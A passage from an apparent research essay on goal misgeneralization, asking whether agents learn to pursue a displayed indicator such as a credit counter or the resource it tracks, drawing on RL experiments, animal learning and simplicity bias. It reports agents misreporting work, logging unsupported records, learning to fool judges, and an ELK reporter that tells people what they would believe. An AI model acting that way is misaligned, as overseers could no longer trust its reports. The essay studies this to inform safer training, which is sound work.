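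An agent can use a displayed score without wanting it to be high. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied an agent trained on the true reward in Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score often influenced the network about as much as the character the agent controlled. During play, they reset the displayed score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, held it fixed, or counted it down from 3,000. The agent's results changed by different amounts, mostly because it died earlier, and the irregular changes clearly made it play worse. One explanation they consider is that the agent had learned which move to make at each score, since Amidar plays out the same way every time. Such an agent would use the score to track its place in the game, and would play badly without it. Maps of what influenced the network looked much the same under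 all four changes, so such maps can't be used to distinguish this use of the display from a desire for a high displayed score.

A reward model can also learn the wrong quantity without visible harm. In a simple grid, Michaud and colleagues gave an agent a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block, which the agent then hid by covering it. The reward model learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible. When they deleted the block, the model gave a reward close to 1 although the agent had reached nothing. Agents trained on this model still did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, even in a new grid with two goals. In that grid, the model gave about 0 for standing on a goal and slightly less everywhere else, so reaching a goal was still the best option. Michaud and colleagues point out that the model would fail badly if the agent could reach an object that removed all the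 goals.

Human feedback adds further sources of error. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on comparisons between pairs of simulated robot movements. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target. The reward model picked the better movement in 96.6% of test pairs, but an arm trained on it succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for an arm trained on the true reward. The arm had learned to spin, which the reward model scored higher than reaching the target. Removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint angles, from the model's input helped a great deal. Errors in the comparisons made the problem worse, as did hiding information that the true reward depended on. A reward model for the credit agent would lack such information if its input included the counter but not the allocation.

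The networks in these experiments predict the reward for the current step, whereas a value function predicts only reward still to come. By the time Seaquest's score goes up, the game has already given the reward, so the score is less useful to a value function than a display that changes before the reward does. The credit counter can be such a display, because credits earned now pay for jobs that earn reward later. But if the counter refreshes late, the message that a job has finished gives the same information sooner. Training can then strengthen the actions that led to the message before the counter changes.

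### Hiding the score from the learner

Researchers were already hiding scores before 2020. In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people compared pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds, a reward model learned from their choices, and an agent trained on the model's output. The researchers blacked out the score in all seven games because the learner could otherwise have trivially inferred the reward from it. They also covered the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, and withheld the signals that mark a lost life or the end of a game. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) hid the score in nine games for the same reason. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) hid both the score and the remaining lives to stop the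 network from relying on clues such as the number of digits in the score.

In many of these runs, a program replaced the human judge and preferred whichever clip had earned more points in the game. The feedback therefore still depended on the points, although the learner saw only a black area where the score had been. Engineers could do the same with the credit agent by rewarding it for credits and hiding the counter. The agent could not then learn to seek a high reading on a counter it had never seen, but it could still learn to seek some other visible sign of credits. Even a simple game can contain several signs of this kind, such as the ship count and the speedometer.

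Hiding a display also removes information the agent may need, as the key-collecting agent needed its drawn keys. A credit agent without a counter would have to try starting jobs to find out whether it had enough credits.

Hiding the display only after training is a poor test of what the agent is pursuing, because an unfamiliar image can disrupt an agent by itself. Ibarz and colleagues discovered this by accident when the black area in their recordings of an expert player did not quite line up with the one in the agents' own frames. The agents learned partly from these recordings, and the mismatch reduced their scores to zero in the games where they depended on the recordings most.

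With language-model agents, engineers can control visibility more precisely. *SEAL* (2026) changes what the agent observes when it uses a tool during training, but leaves the tools, the rewards and the program that checks the result unchanged. "Masking" tool output can still leave it visible to the agent. Wang, Su and colleagues mask the output by not training the agent to produce it, but the agent still reads it. *Agent-as-Tool* (2025) replaces tool output with a filler symbol during training to prevent the reward from leaking through it, which is closer to blacking out a score.

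### Reports and checked end states

When a language-model agent works with files and databases, reward code can read the transcript, including the agent's report of what it did, and the final state of the files and databases. The report corresponds to the counter, and the final state corresponds to the allocation, although the final state is the result of work and not always a resource.

Current training systems use both. *ClawGym II* (2026) computes one reward per attempt from the final state of the agent's workspace, for example by running tests on it. In its office tasks, *Maco-RL* (2026) combines task-specific checks, the state of the environment and a language model's judgment. *EnvFactory* (2026) adds a score for the final database to a score for how well the agent's tool calls match a reference solution, because neither alone is enough to decide whether the agent used its tools correctly.

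The report and the end state differ often enough that it matters which one the reward code reads. Wang, Su and colleagues tested a tutoring agent, based on the model Qwen3.8-27B, that keeps records of what each student has mastered. In one task, a student asked for an explanation of conditional probability and a handout. The agent wrote a good handout, but it also logged a learning event, and the software then updated the student's profile although the student had submitted no work. A language-model judge approved the teaching content in 169 of 180 trials, but in 77 of those 169 (45.6%), the agent had mishandled the records or the order of the work.

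They then trained the agent with a reward function that checks the workspace after every tool call. Any serious violation, such as an unsupported change to a mastery record, sets the whole reward to zero. Otherwise, 70% of the reward depends on whether the agent made the required changes in the right order, and 30% on the assessment of a judge who inspects the saved files and ignores the agent's claims about them.

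Under GRPO, checking the records as well as the text changes what the agent learns. Suppose all eight attempts at a task produce good handouts, but four of them corrupt the student's profile. If a judge who reads only the text gives each attempt 0.95, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing. If checking the records lowers the rewards for the four corrupting attempts to 0, their advantages are about −0.94 and those of the careful attempts are about +0.94.

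After training, the judge approved the content as often as before, but the share of approved trials with other failures fell from 45.6% to 13.7%. This is good evidence that the reward changed how the agent treats the records, but weaker evidence that the agent now aims for accurate records, because it may only have learned to change them less. Its successes rose from 13 to 30 out of 30 when it should have explained something and left the profile alone. They stayed at 12 out of 30 when it had to look up a student's history and update the profile selectively, and fell from 12 to 8 out of 12 on requests to change preferences or reminders. Wang, Su and colleagues did not train agents with parts of the reward removed, so the contribution of the state check alone is unknown.

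Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three sources of reward in *Agent World Model*. They generated 1,000 simulated services, such as online shops, each with its own database, and trained agents of three sizes on a subset of them. In the first version, the reward came from a judge that read only the transcript. In the second, it came from code that compared the database before and after the attempt and also read the final answer. In the third, it came from a judge that had both the transcript and the results of the database check. The third version gave the best results or tied for the best in every test.

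Results for the first two, the database check and the transcript judge, were mixed. On a test of calling software functions, the database check gave better results for the two smaller agents (55.7 against 51.9, and 60.0 against 55.5) and slightly worse ones for the largest. On a test with real online tools, the transcript judge gave better results at all three sizes. Wang, Xu and colleagues attribute the database check's weaker results to faults in the simulated services, which can make a successful attempt look like a failure. However, these tests measure skill, and the agent never faces a choice between a good report and a good end state, so they can't show which of the two it had learned to pursue.

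Judges also add noise. Wang, Xu and colleagues had judges evaluate the same 100 attempts five times each, and the verdict flipped at a rate of 9% with the most consistent model and 24% with the least consistent. In *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a judge that saw the screens and the agent's actions agreed with human labels on about 90% of 296 attempts at smartphone tasks. Such a judge's mistakes mainly slow learning down if they are random. But if the judge tends to approve failed attempts that look right on the screen, its mistakes reward the agent for what the screen shows. The agent may then learn to cause such mistakes, as happened in an experiment that *Gaia2* (2026) reports.

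One remedy is to let the judge test the live system before it decides. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a move from judges that read a fixed log to judges that do this. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains a judge to decide when a test is necessary and rewards it for verdicts that match an automatic check.

Checking the end state can therefore favour pursuing the state over pursuing the report, but only through attempts in which the two disagree. The checked state may itself be an indicator of something else. A mastery record is supposed to show what a student knows, and a check of the record can't distinguish an agent that wants accurate records from one that wants students to learn. In the tutoring experiment, the students were scripted programs, so the agent had no learning to pursue beyond the record.

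## How credit is divided between cues that always appear together

Timing can make one cue more useful than another, as it did with the score displays in Seaquest and Breakout. If the counter and another sign of the allocation change at the same time, neither has an advantage in timing, but the value function still has to give each some weight. Psychologists met the same problem in the 1960s, in animals that received two signals before every shock or reward. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how learning divides credit between such signals, and training code adjusts a simple value function in almost the same way.

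### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

The rule gives each cue *i* a strength *V*ᵢ. The animal's expectation of reward is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

Δ*V*ᵢ = αᵢ (λ − Σ *V*ⱼ),

where λ is the reward that arrived and αᵢ is the cue's *salience*, or how readily the animal learns about it. (The full rule has another constant for the reward, set to 1 here.) The bracket is the *prediction error*, and all the cues share it. How much an animal learns about one cue therefore depends on how well all the cues together predicted the reward.

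Suppose the credit agent sees two cues before each job that earns reward. One is the counter, with a salience of 0.4. The other is a small light, with a salience of 0.1, which the scheduler switches on when the allocation is large enough for a job. The light depends directly on the allocation, so it can serve as the resource cue. Both cues start with a strength of zero, and the total reward is 1.

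| Trial | Prediction error | Counter afterwards | Resource cue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| many | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The counter gains four times as much associative strength as the light on every trial. Learning stops when the strengths reach 0.8 and 0.2, because their sum then equals the reward. If the agent then sees only the counter because of a fault, it predicts a value of 0.8, compared with 0.2 if it sees only the light. If training continued, an action that produced only a high counter would at first get about four times as much reinforcement as one that produced only the light.

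Gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, gives the same numbers. If a value function multiplies each input *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and sums the results, gradient descent on the squared error with step size η changes each weight by η*x*ᵢ times the prediction error. The cue's contribution, *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, therefore changes by η*x*ᵢ² times the error, so its salience is η*x*ᵢ². With a step size of 0.1, a counter with an input of 2 and a light with an input of 1 have saliences of 0.4 and 0.1. Doubling an input quadruples its salience and so raises its share of the credit. In reinforcement learning, *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) replaces λ, and the error is the δ that strengthened the move towards a key in Keys and Chests.

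Strengths of 0.2 and 0.8 would have predicted the reward just as well, and so would 3 and −2. The data require only that the two add up to 1. Where learning ends up depends on where it starts:

final *V*ᵢ = initial *V*ᵢ + (αᵢ / Σαⱼ) × (λ − sum of the initial strengths).

Suppose the engineers add the counter only after the agent has learned that the light predicts the whole reward. The light starts with a strength of 1 and the counter with 0, so the error is zero and the counter gains nothing, however long the two appear together. Psychologists call this *blocking*. A much shorter head start is enough to change which cue dominates. Five trials with the light alone bring its strength to about 0.41. When the counter is then added, the light ends at 0.53 and the counter at 0.47, although the counter is four times as salient.

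Blocking lasts only as long as the agent predicts the reward correctly. If the reward for a job later rises from 1 to 1.5, the new error of 0.5 is divided between the cues according to their salience, and the counter gains 0.4. An engineer who wants to know which cue the value function relies on would therefore need to know the order in which the cues first appeared and the reward history, as well as the final stretch of matched training.

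### Deep networks

A deep network divides credit differently from this linear model because its weights lie in successive layers. Each cue's contribution is a product of several weights, so a contribution that is already larger also grows faster. Suppose each of the two cues reaches the output through two successive weights, all starting at 0.1. With the same inputs of 2 and 1 and small steps, gradient descent ends with about 0.93 for the counter and 0.07 for the light. If the weights start at 0.01, the split is about 0.99 to 0.01. The initial size of the weights, which has nothing to do with credits, can therefore determine whether the less salient cue keeps any noticeable value.

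The linear model also assumes that the cues' contributions add up. A network can instead learn a feature that responds only when the counter and the light appear together, so that the network predicts almost no reward from either one alone, or a feature that responds fully to either. Both networks would predict the reward perfectly in matched training, as does the linear model with its weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Salience also changes during training, because the early layers learn what to detect while the later layers learn how much reward it predicts.

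### Blocking and overshadowing in rats

Animals are not linear either, so experiments on them test how far the rule extends. Kamin (1967) describes the classic experiments in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*. Hungry rats first learned to press a bar for food. Then, four times a day, a three-minute signal came on and ended in a half-second electric shock. Frightened rats press less, so Kamin measured fear by dividing the number of presses during the signal by the total for the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the signal had no effect, and 0 means the rat did not press at all during the signal. Each group had 8 to 20 rats. Kamin's companion report, *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, adds groups with shorter and longer training.

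| Training with shock | Median ratio when tested with the light alone |
|---|---|
| 8 trials of noise and light together | 0.05 |
| 4 trials of noise, then 8 of both | 0.26 |
| 16 trials of noise, then 8 of both | 0.45 |
| 16 trials of noise, then 24 of both | 0.45 |
| 24 trials of noise, no light | 0.44 |

Rats that had first learned about the noise responded to the light like rats that had never had the light paired with a shock. Tripling the number of joint trials made no difference, and less earlier training on the noise only partly blocked learning about the light. The rule predicts all three results. Earlier training on the light also blocked learning about the noise.

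The rats had noticed the light. When the light was first added to the noise, the median ratio of 153 rats rose from 0.02 to 0.15, so the change made them slightly less afraid. Another group received the noise and light together without a shock, and after a single trial those rats were clearly less afraid of the pair. A learner can therefore notice a cue even when it is blocked. Similarly, showing that a network reads the counter accurately does not show that its value function gives the counter any weight.

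Pearce and Hall (1980) describe two kinds of explanation for such failures to learn. In the first, which includes the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the shock stops producing learning because the animal already expects it. In the second, the animal loses the ability to learn about the cue. The difference would matter for the credit agent if its rewards later increased, because a counter that had only been redundant would then gain value, while one that the network had learned to ignore might not.

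The 0.8 and 0.2 of the worked example correspond to *overshadowing*, in which a strong cue reduces learning about a weaker one from the first joint trial. Ivan Pavlov reported it in 1927. His dogs did not respond to the weaker of two signals trained together, although they did respond to it when it was trained alone. Kamin noted that some of these dogs had earlier learned about the stronger signal separately, which would make the result partly blocking. His own rats, trained on noise and light together from the start, all showed some fear of each. This is consistent with the rule, which gives even the weaker cue a share, but the sizes of the shares can't be determined from suppression ratios. The rule fits less well with evidence, cited by Schmidt and De Houwer (2019), that overshadowing diminishes with extended training, because under the rule the shares stay fixed once the error reaches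 zero.

Blocking has also proved hard to reproduce. In *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, Maes, Boddez and colleagues report fifteen experiments with mice and rats, none of which produced a significant effect. The last, a preregistered repetition of a published study, used 60 rats, which gave it a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect of the published size. Taken together, the results were nearly eight times as likely if there was no blocking as if there was. In the final experiment, rats responded little to the added light whether or not they had first learned about the other cue. Both groups could learn about the light when it appeared alone, so Maes and colleagues conclude that the other cue had overshadowed it equally in both.

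In *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, Soto replies that most of these failures were to be expected. In ten of the experiments, the two cues came from the same sense, such as two sounds. Newer theories hold that animals tend to treat similar cues as a single whole. What they learned about one cue then carries over only partly to the pair, or else they treat the pair and each of its parts as the same thing. Either would weaken blocking, and both resemble the networks that do not simply add up their cues. In three more experiments, the control animals hardly responded to the added cue, so the other animals could not respond measurably less. That leaves two surprising failures, both in mice. Soto acknowledges that, to his knowledge, nobody had directly tested whether similar cues reduce blocking. In *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and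 informative*, Maes and colleagues defend their conclusion that researchers do not know well enough when blocking occurs.

For a linear value function, blocking follows from the arithmetic, whether or not it occurs in rats. The failures to find blocking in rats matter for learners that may combine cues in other ways, as deep networks do. Training such an agent on the resource cue first might do little to stop it from learning to value a counter added later, especially if both cues are numbers in similar type on the same screen.

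### Rats that approach the lever

The rule gives each cue a strength but doesn't specify what the animal does when the cue appears. Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, showed that animals with the same training can respond very differently. In each session, an illuminated lever came out of the wall 25 times, for eight seconds each time. As it retracted, a food pellet dropped into a cup elsewhere on the wall, whatever the rat had done. The lever was the indicator and the food was the resource, and the two always went together.

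The rats came from two lines, bred for high or low activity in unfamiliar surroundings. When the lever appeared, rats from the high-activity line learned to run to it, while rats from the low-activity line learned to run to the food cup. Both lines learned at about the same speed. Rats that have not been selectively bred divide less sharply. Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*, pooled data on 1,878 rats and classed 35% as lever-approachers, 30% as cup-approachers and 35% as intermediate, using cut-offs they call somewhat arbitrary. Both heredity and early experience affected which group a rat fell into.

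The rats could approach the lever and still collect the pellet, so approaching it does not show that they preferred it to food. Flagel and colleagues therefore also let the rats poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear for two seconds, without food. Both lines worked for the lever more than control rats did, and the effect was stronger in the lever-approachers. This test resembles the button that raises only the counter, but the rats had no second button for food, so they never had to choose between the lever and food.

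A better test is to make the food less attractive and see whether the rat still approaches the lever. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports that this reduces approach to the food cup but not to the lever. Other groups have found the same, though *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* notes that Derman and colleagues have contested it.

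The rats that approach the lever may still not want it. *The Origins of Individual Differences in How Learning Is Expressed in Rats* suggests that food reinforces their movement towards the lever as a habit, while rats that approach the food cup act on an expectation of food. A habit would survive devaluation of the food because it doesn't depend on the food's value. The same doubt applies to the key-collecting agent, since a fixed order of actions could look like a desire for keys.

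Measurements of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, suggest that the two groups also learn differently. In lever-approachers, the dopamine response to the lever grew over six sessions and the response to food shrank, much as δ moves from a reward to the cue that predicts it. In cup-approachers, the response to food stayed high although they had learned to expect it. Flagel and colleagues then gave rats a dopamine-blocking drug during seven training sessions and tested them without it in the eighth. Rats from the lever-approaching line had not learned to approach the lever, but rats from the cup-approaching line had learned to approach the cup.

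Researchers disagree about whether these findings mean that dopamine carries a prediction error or that it makes cues attractive. A recent review, *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, considers the second view a better fit because both groups had learned the prediction. *Dual Reward Prediction Components Yield Pavlovian Sign- and Goal-Tracking* keeps the prediction error but splits the predicted reward into a "sign" and a "goal" component, with a different one dominating in each group. The drug result is also less clear-cut, because *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes* found that one type of dopamine receptor was necessary for learning to approach the cup too. However, the cue for cup approach in that study was a click, which an animal can't run to as it can to a lever.

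Temperament is only part of the explanation. *Learning what to approach* (Eshel and Steinberg, 2018) describes work by Lee and colleagues in which changing one simple feature of the task changed which strategy the animals used. Similarly, an agent's design and the details of its task could influence whether it pursues the counter or the allocation, even while the two match perfectly.

### Tokens that animals would not give up

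The lever-approaching rats lost no food by attending to the indicator, but Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for shows and advertisements, saw other animals lose food this way. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes a raccoon that had to put coins in a metal box to earn food. With one coin, it rubbed the coin against the inside of the box and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. With two, it rubbed them together for seconds or even minutes, and the rubbing got worse over time although it earned no food.

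Pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a bank, usually four or five for each reward. They did this quickly at first, but over weeks or months they began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually they took about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and a pig could end up without enough to eat for the day. When the Brelands made the pigs hungrier, the behaviour became stronger.

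A raccoon rubs and washes a crayfish before eating it, and a pig roots for food with its snout. The Brelands therefore proposed that trained behaviour drifts towards a species' instincts for getting food. On this account, the animals were treating the coins as food rather than valuing money for itself, much as the agent in Keys and Chests may have mistaken the drawn keys for real ones. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) likewise considered such cases closer to Pavlov's conditioning, in which a signal for food comes to trigger feeding behaviour, than to learning from the consequences of an action.

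A later experiment with rats fits this. Rats that traded ball bearings for food delivered them more slowly than rats that traded them for water, according to *A study of misbehavior*, Behaviorist Book Club's summary of work by Boakes and colleagues. If the rats had simply become attached to ball bearings, the type of reward should have made less difference.

The Brelands describe cases from thousands of animals, without control groups and with few counts, so their report shows that such behaviour occurs but not how often. A network trained from scratch also has no feeding instincts. Still, the pigs kept handling the coins for weeks even though this delayed their food. Losing reward may therefore not be enough to remove a strong response that a learner has attached to a token.

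### The value function and the policy in CoinRun

Individual rats responded differently to the lever, but differences can also arise within a single artificial agent, as when the CoinRun agent's policy and value function learned different goals. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode, so the coin, the wall beside it and the direction "right" were matched cues for the same reward.

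To test whether the value function used the coin or the end wall, Langosco and colleagues collected 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The average value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin had no discernible effect at any stage. They also computed which pixels the estimate was most sensitive to. It was at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin, though the coin mattered in some images. Maps of pixel sensitivity are hard to interpret, so the comparison of averages is the stronger evidence.

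The large wall seems to have overshadowed the small coin. A linear rule would still have given the coin some of the credit, unless the coin's salience was close to zero. A share too small to detect is easier to explain in a deep network, where one cue's early lead over another grows during training, but the experiment did not test this by varying the size of the coin or the wall.

The policy did not follow these estimates. If it had, the agent would have stopped at the wall it could pass through, or come back to it, but it walked on in all 114 cases while the value estimate fell. Yet the policy and the value function had trained on the same episodes and shared most of their network. Both used the same layers to process the image, and each had separate layers on top to produce its output.

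Langosco and colleagues attribute the split to different inductive biases, meaning that the value function and the policy tend towards different solutions among those that fit the training. Their different tasks probably contributed. The value function had to estimate how likely the agent was to reach the coin and how soon, and the wall was a good sign that the end was near. The policy only had to choose the next move, and moving right was nearly always correct. Since the episode ended at the coin, the policy never had to learn to stop there.

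The credit agent's value function and policy also have different roles. The value function estimates how many jobs the agent can still pay for, and a number on the screen is convenient for that. The policy chooses actions, and may do well by finishing whatever job comes next. A split of 0.8 to 0.2 in the value function would therefore not show what the policy pursued.

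## Simplicity and ease of detection in neural networks

The CoinRun value function may have come to depend on the end wall rather than the coin because the wall was larger and easier to detect. Researchers often explain such results by *simplicity bias*, a learning method's tendency to find simple solutions over others that fit the data equally well. If pursuing a high counter reading is simpler than pursuing a large allocation, this bias favours a drive for the counter reading.

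A solution can count as simple because it is short to describe, because a network can easily compute it from the input, or because training finds it early. These properties do not always occur together. The rule "answer yes if an odd number of these 16 switches are on" takes one sentence to describe, but a network with a single layer cannot compute it. A weighted sum of 1,000 pixels with arbitrary weights takes thousands of bits to write down, but a single layer can compute it. Training also usually picks up a common pattern before a rare one, even if both are equally short to describe and equally easy to compute.

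### What ten bits are worth

Description length is the measure of simplicity with the most exact theory. It is the number of bits needed to write a hypothesis about what earns reward in a chosen code. A *description-length prior* gives a hypothesis of *L* bits a weight of 2^−*L* before any data arrive, so each extra bit halves the weight. If "reward rises with the number in the corner" takes 50 bits and "reward rises with the credits the scheduler will accept" takes 60, the prior favours the first hypothesis by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. Data change this ratio only when one hypothesis predicts them better than the other. In matched training both predict every reward equally well, so the ratio is still 1,024 to 1 after a million episodes.

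Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, apply this idea to neural networks. They model the learner as choosing the solution with the lowest total cost,

*L* + *N* × *D*,

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the solution, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D* is the average number of bits per example that its imperfect predictions waste. A longer solution that predicts better takes over once the number of examples exceeds

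*N** = (*L*_long − *L*_short) / (*D*_short − *D*_long).

If the display goes stale in one episode out of ten thousand, and each stale reading favors the allocation hypothesis over the counter hypothesis by 5 bits, the average evidence is 0.0005 bits per episode. The allocation hypothesis then makes up its 10-bit deficit after 20,000 episodes, when the agent has seen about two stale readings. Two may be enough for an ideal learner, but gradient descent could need many more, because two updates out of 20,000 barely change the weights. In matched training the display is never stale, so this evidence never accumulates and the learner never switches to the allocation hypothesis.

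To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was less than or greater than 5. Each image also had a colour that partly predicted the answer, and a watermark in its last column of pixels. To use the watermarks, a network had to memorise a set of patterns. The researchers estimated *L* by training on larger and larger samples and adding up the excess errors, so "short" in practice meant "learned from few examples". The sample sizes at which the networks switched between features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted ones, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a jump.

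More data moved networks from colour to the shape of the digit, which was the intended feature. But where the watermarks predicted the answer better than the shape did, more data moved networks to the watermarks. In both cases the networks moved towards the better predictor. Matched training has no better predictor, because the measurement and the resource predict equally well.

The 10 bits in the example also depend on the code in which we write the hypotheses. In the scheduler's own program, the allocation is a single variable, while the display takes extra lines to describe. A language made for describing images can express the number in the corner briefly but has no name for the allocation. Translating between two general-purpose codes changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can easily exceed 10. We therefore can't say which drive the prior favours until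 we know what serves as the code. For a network, this is some combination of its architecture, initial weights and training method.

Training does not draw networks from such a prior either. A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, suggests that the result might be similar because a simple goal fixes the values of fewer weights. It therefore fills a larger part of the space of possible networks, and training is more likely to end up there. A commenter replies that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more. The post reports no experiments on either idea, but one of its examples, taken from *Goal Misgeneralization*, fits the reply. An agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. It first learned to chop whatever was there, and later learned the more complex behaviour of stopping when about six trees were left, because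 that earned more reward. A credit agent that first learned to raise the counter would have no such reason to change, as long as its training stayed matched.

### A number to read or a resource to point to

For a small network that reacts directly to the screen, the counter seems simpler than the allocation. The digits always appear in the same place, and a few layers can turn them into a number. To pursue the allocation separately, the network would need something like a memory of refused jobs and a rule for when not to rely on the screen. In matched training this extra machinery never increases reward, so training does not encourage it to develop.

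For an agent that plans, simplicity can instead favor a drive for the allocation itself over a drive for its measurement. Before starting a job, such an agent has to predict whether the scheduler will accept it and which jobs it could still run afterwards. It therefore needs an internal variable that falls by 5 when it starts a job and rises by 12 when the job is finished. Once that variable exists, a drive for the allocation only has to refer to it. If the agent's model of the cluster has 1,024 variables, specifying one of them takes 10 bits.

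The display may take more bits to specify for this agent. The agent can plan its jobs without predicting what its own screen will look like, so its model may contain no variable for the counter. A drive for a high counter would then have to specify where the digits are and how they depend on the allocation. If that takes 10 bits more than a pointer to the allocation, a drive for the allocation is 1,024 times as likely under the prior.

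The target of the drive depends mainly on what the agent represents when the drive forms. Early in training, a network may be able to detect digits but not yet plan, and a drive that forms then could stay attached to the displayed number after the agent has learned to model the cluster. Some agents also plan by predicting future screens, so their models represent the display. Even a variable that goes from 20 to 15 to 27 might represent the number on the screen rather than the allocation, since the counter takes the same values. An engineer could test this by refusing a job while the counter still shows 100. If the variable drops, it tracks the allocation.

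### Reporting the truth or what a person would believe

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe the same choice for an AI that answers questions. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted footage looks good. In their main example, the cameras guard a diamond in a vault. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage would still look good, although the predictor may represent internally that the diamond is gone.

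The natural remedy is to train a *reporter*, a second program that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the correct answers for situations simple enough for them to judge. Two kinds of reporter would answer all of these questions correctly. A *direct translator* puts into words what the predictor has represented about the diamond. A *human simulator* works out what a person who watched the footage would say. Their answers differ only when that person would be wrong, as when somebody fools the camera. The diamond corresponds to the allocation and the footage to the counter.

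Once the predictor is advanced enough, the human simulator may be a simpler reporter than the translator. The translator has to connect the predictor's concepts to human words, and that connection could be long and complicated if the predictor represents the world in terms unlike ours. The human simulator needs a model of how people draw conclusions from video, and that model doesn't have to grow as the predictor becomes more advanced.

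On the other hand, human judgement is also complicated. The translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, whereas the simulator has to draw its own conclusions from the footage, so a penalty on computing time might favour the translator. The translator may also need to be no longer than the part of the predictor that does the predicting, plus a part that depends only on how people describe the world. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal if they found a single plausible predictor for which the simulator is simpler, and did not try to show that such predictors are common.

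Some proposals would penalise the simulator without measuring its length. One would reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, on the assumption that a simulator's answers depend only on what is visible. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A simulator could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and report one of the many situations that would fit the footage. Its answers would then vary enough to avoid the penalty, and it would still be much simpler than the translator wherever the original human simulator is. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes the same problem for a chatbot trained on questions whose answers the questioner knows. That training does not favour telling the truth over telling the questioner what the questioner believes.

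A length penalty is more likely to favour the indicator in the credit example than in the vault. A credit agent only needs to read a number to pursue the wrong quantity, whereas a reporter has to learn a large model of a person to give the wrong answer about the diamond.

### Two features that predict equally well

When two features predict an image's label equally well, a neural network can learn mostly one of them. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify images that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. The networks learned mostly colour when shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, and mostly shape when shape and texture did. Hermann and Lampinen measured this by freezing each trained network and fitting a linear readout to recover each property from the network's internal activity.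 The less favoured property was sometimes harder to recover than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

The readouts also worked on untrained networks, where colour was again easiest to recover, then shape, then texture. The networks' preference after training therefore matched what was already easy to detect with random initial weights. Engineers could use this as a quick test on the credit agent by making screens on which the counter disagrees with the job messages, showing them to the untrained network, and checking which of the two a linear readout recovers better.

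Networks may even rely mainly on an easy feature when a harder one is more reliable. Hermann and Lampinen trained a five-layer network on strings of 32 binary inputs. Sixteen of the inputs contained a feature that a single layer could extract, and the other sixteen contained one that required combining inputs non-linearly, like the odd-or-even rule for switches. The harder feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, but the network already relied mainly on the easier one when it agreed only 80% of the time.

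Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found a more extreme preference. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. For the simplest feature, all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, so one cut separates them. For harder features, the two classes alternate in five or seven bands. Although every feature was fully predictive, the networks used only the simplest. Shuffling all the harder features among the examples left the predictions intact, while shuffling the simple one reduced accuracy to chance. This held even when there were 249 harder features and only one simple one.

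Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten 0 on top of each photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 on top of each photograph of a truck. Several standard image networks classified these images perfectly using only the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs without digits, so it could learn the harder feature. Combining several independently trained networks did not solve the problem, because they all relied on the same simple feature.

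In a further test, the simple feature gave the right answer only 95% of the time, while each of the harder ones always did. Networks that could reach 100% accuracy from the harder features alone still used the simple one and stayed at about 95%.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found a similar preference in a linear model with 300 inputs. One input always predicted the correct label, another predicted it 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and the rest were noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly, yet it scored below 40% on test data in which the large input was usually wrong.

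| Experiment | Easier feature is right | Harder feature is right | Feature the model relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermann and Lampinen | 80% | 90% | mainly the easier |
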